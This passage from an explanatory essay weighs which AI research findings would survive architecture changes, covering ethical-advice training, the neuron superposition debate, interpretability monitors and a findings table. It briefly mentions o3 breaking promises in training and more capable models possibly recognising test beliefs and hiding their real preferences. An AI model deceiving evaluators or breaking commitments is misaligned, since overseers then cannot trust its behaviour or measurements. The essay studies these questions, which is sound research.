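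A developer can use this finding immediately because it distinguishes between two training sets that look equally good on the original test, which no theorem about all learners could do. But the finding probably depends on what the model had already learned. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing in which people who give good advice are also expected to follow it. A robot trained only on camera images and joint movements would not have learned that connection.

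Even within one company's models, the effect has limits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to very different situations, but Lindsey's comment is a reason not to assume that other training will.

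### When a specific premise goes out of date

Premises about architecture, training and data have a cost, because they can be wrong, or stop being true when the technology changes.

Researchers have long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which they call superposition. In one well-known example, a neuron responded to both cars and dogs. If superposition is common, looking at one neuron at a time is a poor way to understand a network, so researchers built sparse autoencoders, extra networks meant to separate the mixed concepts.

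Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had worked on the research that made superposition famous, but he disputed the idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). According to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90 percent of the neurons Cammarata audited in the language model Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main job, only about 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron with one job in each direction doesn't count as mixed.

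*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is weaker than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in another.

Africa describes Cammarata's view as a working hypothesis, and one audit of one model can't settle it. But anyone who chose a research method because neurons are hopelessly mixed now has to check that premise again. Cammarata attributes some of the earlier evidence to weak tools and some to older architectures. If weak tools explain the evidence, researchers were wrong all along, but if older architectures explain it, the premise was true of the networks they studied and stopped being true when people built different ones.

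If neurons are mostly clean, a network should be easier to explain fully than people thought. Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless moved away from that goal in December 2026. Lindsey explained that fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Work on translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

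A theorist who needs to know whether a trained network plans with an internal utility function can't expect interpretability researchers to supply a complete description of the network soon. A critic of general claims who wants guidance based on the details of the system has the same problem. For now, both have to rely on partial facts, such as how the model behaves under different beliefs and what its monitors detect.

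### What would survive a new architecture

Suppose companies replaced transformers with something quite different. The findings about training would not all fare equally well.

| Finding | What it depends on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The equation for how a trait's average changes | Answers that have probabilities | Still true, but still unable to forecast anything alone |
| The growth rule for GRPO | Training that reinforces above-average attempts | Plausible, with a newly fitted constant |
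| Varied training favours general strategies | Learning that carries over between tasks | Plausible if the new system also shares what it learns |
| Giving ethical advice improves a model's own conduct | Tests on older Claude models | Unknown until someone repeats the experiment |
| The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 or 9 percent of the time | One stage of one training run | Evidence about o3 only |
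| About 90 percent of neurons have one main job | An audit of Qwen3-32B | Needs a new audit, and has no meaning if the system has no neurons |

The findings most likely to last need the most new measurements before anyone can use them. Less lasting findings are easier to act on now, and one that holds for only two generations of models can still improve both generations. Some of these facts can be discovered only once there is a system to examine, just as nobody in 1920 could have found the weak blade in a turbojet that had not yet been built. They may stop mattering when engineers replace that system.

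A measurement method can remain useful after its results are out of date. The method of Højmark and colleagues requires a system that can learn from documents and act on what it has learned, but the system need not be a transformer. They are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might recognise the invented beliefs and hide their real preferences. The method could therefore fail on a future transformer but work on a less capable system with a new architecture.
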